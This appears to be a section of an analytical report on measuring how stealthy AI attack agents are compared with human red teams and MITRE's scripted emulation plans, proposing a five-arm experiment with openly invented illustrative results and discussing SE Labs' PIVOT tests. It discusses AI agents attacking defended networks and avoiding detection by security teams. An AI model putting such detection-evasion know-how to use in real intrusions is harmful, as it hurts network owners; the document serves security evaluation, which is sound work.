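A plan contains human judgement, such as the decision to hide the AirByte emails, but that judgement is fixed before the test. If an employee notices something anyway and phones the security team, the script carries on, while a human attacker might stop for the day, switch to another account or abandon the attack.

MITRE's plans can only cover groups that investigators have detected, so the stealthiest human attackers are the least likely to appear in them. A plan shows how one team reconstructed a known attack, so measuring skilled human stealth requires having people attack a defended network.

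Even then, human attackers have no single level of stealth. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, carried out simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that in both cases the attackers gained control of the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other detected nothing. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, describes the agency's attempt to draw lessons from the contrast. A tester who had only the second case might conclude that defenders never detect professional red teams.

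The closest published comparison of people and AI is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, with nine valid findings (about 82 per cent of its submissions). Participants were scored on finding weaknesses, so the results don't show who would have stayed hidden from a security team. The agents are also a year old.

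No study seems to have run an emulation plan, human attackers and AI agents against the same defended range. Several papers cover parts of this comparison. Balassone and colleagues gave one model the profiles of five real groups and set it against live defenders, but used neither step-by-step plans nor human attackers. Mamun and colleagues did not test which of their agents' actions standard monitoring would detect, leaving that to future work. Dawson and Wood plan to compare their AI judges' verdicts with those of human experts and EDR software, but have not yet done so.

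### A proposal for a five-arm experiment

An experiment with five kinds of attacker could fill the gap. This is a proposal, and the results used to illustrate it are invented. In each arm, or group of runs, the attacker would try to steal the engineering firm's bid prices while the same defenders watched.

| Arm | Who chooses the route? | Who can react during the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan | MITRE | Nobody |
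| Unpublished variant | The testers | Nobody |
| Free red team | The red team | The red team |
| AI given the plan | MITRE | The AI, within the plan |
| Free AI | The AI | The AI |

For each arm, the testers would record how often the attacker got the prices before the defenders responded, and when the first real detection occurred. Five of the ten possible comparisons are fairly easy to interpret.

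| Comparison | What it isolates | What could still confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan and unpublished variant | The product's familiarity with the plan | The new procedures may be quieter or noisier |
| Published plan and AI given the plan | The effect of having an AI carry out the steps | The AI may change the procedures |
| AI given the plan and free AI | The effect of letting the AI choose its route | The free AI may remember the plan |
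| Unpublished variant and free red team | The effect of human choices during the attack | The red team may be more skilled than the variant's authors |
| Free red team and free AI | The difference between people and AI | Tools, working hours and team size |

The other five comparisons change several things at once. The published plan and the red team differ in familiarity and human freedom. The unpublished variant and the AI given the plan differ in their procedures and in the attacker. The unpublished variant and the free AI differ in who chose the route and who can react. The red team and the AI given the plan differ in their freedom and in whether they are human.

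A tester who uses MITRE's plan as the baseline compares only the published plan and the free AI. Suppose the published plan succeeds in 10 per cent of its runs (the script is fixed, but analysts respond faster on some days than others), the AI given the plan in 20 per cent, the free AI in 40 per cent and the human red team in 60 per cent. With only two arms, the tester could report that the AI was four times as successful as the human baseline. The full experiment would show that the free AI did worse than the human red team, and that 10 points of its lead over the script came from carrying out the plan differently and 20 from choosing its own route.

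To separate the rules' familiarity with the published plan from the variant's difficulty, testers could repeat both scripts with detection rules from before MITRE published the plan. Suppose the current rules detect 36 of 40 steps in the published plan and 26 of 40 in the variant, a gap of 10. If the old rules detect 28 and 24, a gap of 4, then the variant was probably always harder to detect by about 4 steps, and familiarity accounts for the other 6. This assumes that general improvements to the rules helped equally against both scripts. The test is also practical only for products whose old rules testers can restore, which excludes most cloud services.

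The second addition would separate the effect of the red team's choice of route from the effect of its reactions to defenders. The testers could run the variant and the red team under two conditions, once with defenders who only record and once with defenders who respond. For the first condition, they would calculate afterwards when the defenders would have responded. If the red team leads the variant by 10 points without responses and by 40 with them, reacting to defenders accounts for roughly 30 points.

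### Keeping the five arms comparable

Every attacker should start on the same workstation, through the same kind of connection, and with the same facts about the network. The goal should be to reach the prices by any route. The testers should give the red team and the AI the same scope rules and the same reason to hide, for instance by telling both that a confirmed detection ends the run.

The defenders shouldn't know which attacker they are facing, but this is hard to arrange because an analyst who has seen the published plan once will recognise it. Running the arms in random order and rotating the analysts would help. The same script should also run at intervals throughout the experiment to check that the product hasn't drifted.

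Recruiting enough human red teams is the hardest part of the design. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, but a red team that attacks the firm a second time already knows where the prices are, so each team can provide only one clean run per network. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent takes about 42 runs in each arm, so a test on a single network would need 42 human teams, which few testers could hire.

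At the university study's rate of $60 an hour for a professional tester, a team of four working for 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, would cost about $3,700. Forty-two such teams would cost about $155,000, compared with about $7,000 for 42 GPT-6.2 Astra runs at their median price. Ten teams would be cheaper but would give too few runs to rank people against AI unless the gap was very large.

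Some problems would remain even with unlimited money. A hired red team may be better or worse than the state hackers readers have in mind. An agent can work through the night while people sleep, so equal elapsed time doesn't mean equal effort. The testers also have to decide whether the red team may use AI tools. Allowing them would mean the baseline is no longer purely human, but banning them could leave people without tools they normally rely on.

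### Human testers and the decline in MITRE participation

Testers might find some of the human evidence in tests that other organisations already run. In a programme called PIVOT, run by the British security-testing company SE Labs, a team of ethical hackers imitates known attack groups. According to Poireault, testing began in July 2026 and was due to end in October, and SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have entered.

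SE Labs deals with the familiarity problem in PIVOT by not disclosing which groups it is imitating until testing is complete, according to the programme's page, *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. In the pilot, vendors also couldn't retune their products beyond the standard updates that every customer receives, according to SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*. The vendors joined on the understanding that the results would stay private, so there are no earlier figures to use.

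It is less clear how much freedom the hackers have. According to the programme's page, every product faces the same attack scenarios, while the account of the pilot describes attacks that evolve and adapt. Both can be true only within limits, because if a hacker changes course when one product blocks a login, the next product no longer faces quite the same attack. PIVOT may therefore fall somewhere between a MITRE plan and a free red team, and readers will need the published method to tell where.

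The programme arrives as vendors are leaving MITRE's. Poireault counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced they were withdrawing from the 2025 round. Prinos and Brush note that these three are among the six companies the analyst firm Gartner ranks as leaders, and that the six together hold 57.7 per cent of the enterprise market.

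A laboratory can run MITRE's plans against a product whether or not its vendor took part in the evaluation, so the plans are no worse as scripts when vendors stay out. But there are then fewer published results to check a local rerun against. For example, MITRE has no result for Microsoft Defender on the 2025 plan. If a team runs that plan against Defender and half the steps go unnoticed, it can't easily tell whether the product is weak or badly set up.

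MITRE formed an advisory council in February 2026 to support ATT&CK's long-term future, including the evaluations. It also promises more dialogue with vendors in its 2026 round. That could bring some vendors back, but it could also make vendors more familiar with the attacks before the test.

PIVOT's results could show how far SE Labs' hackers got against each product and when the product first detected them, if SE Labs publishes those details. MITRE's plans can't provide this information. An AI agent would still have to attack the same network under the same rules before PIVOT's results could serve as a baseline for it.
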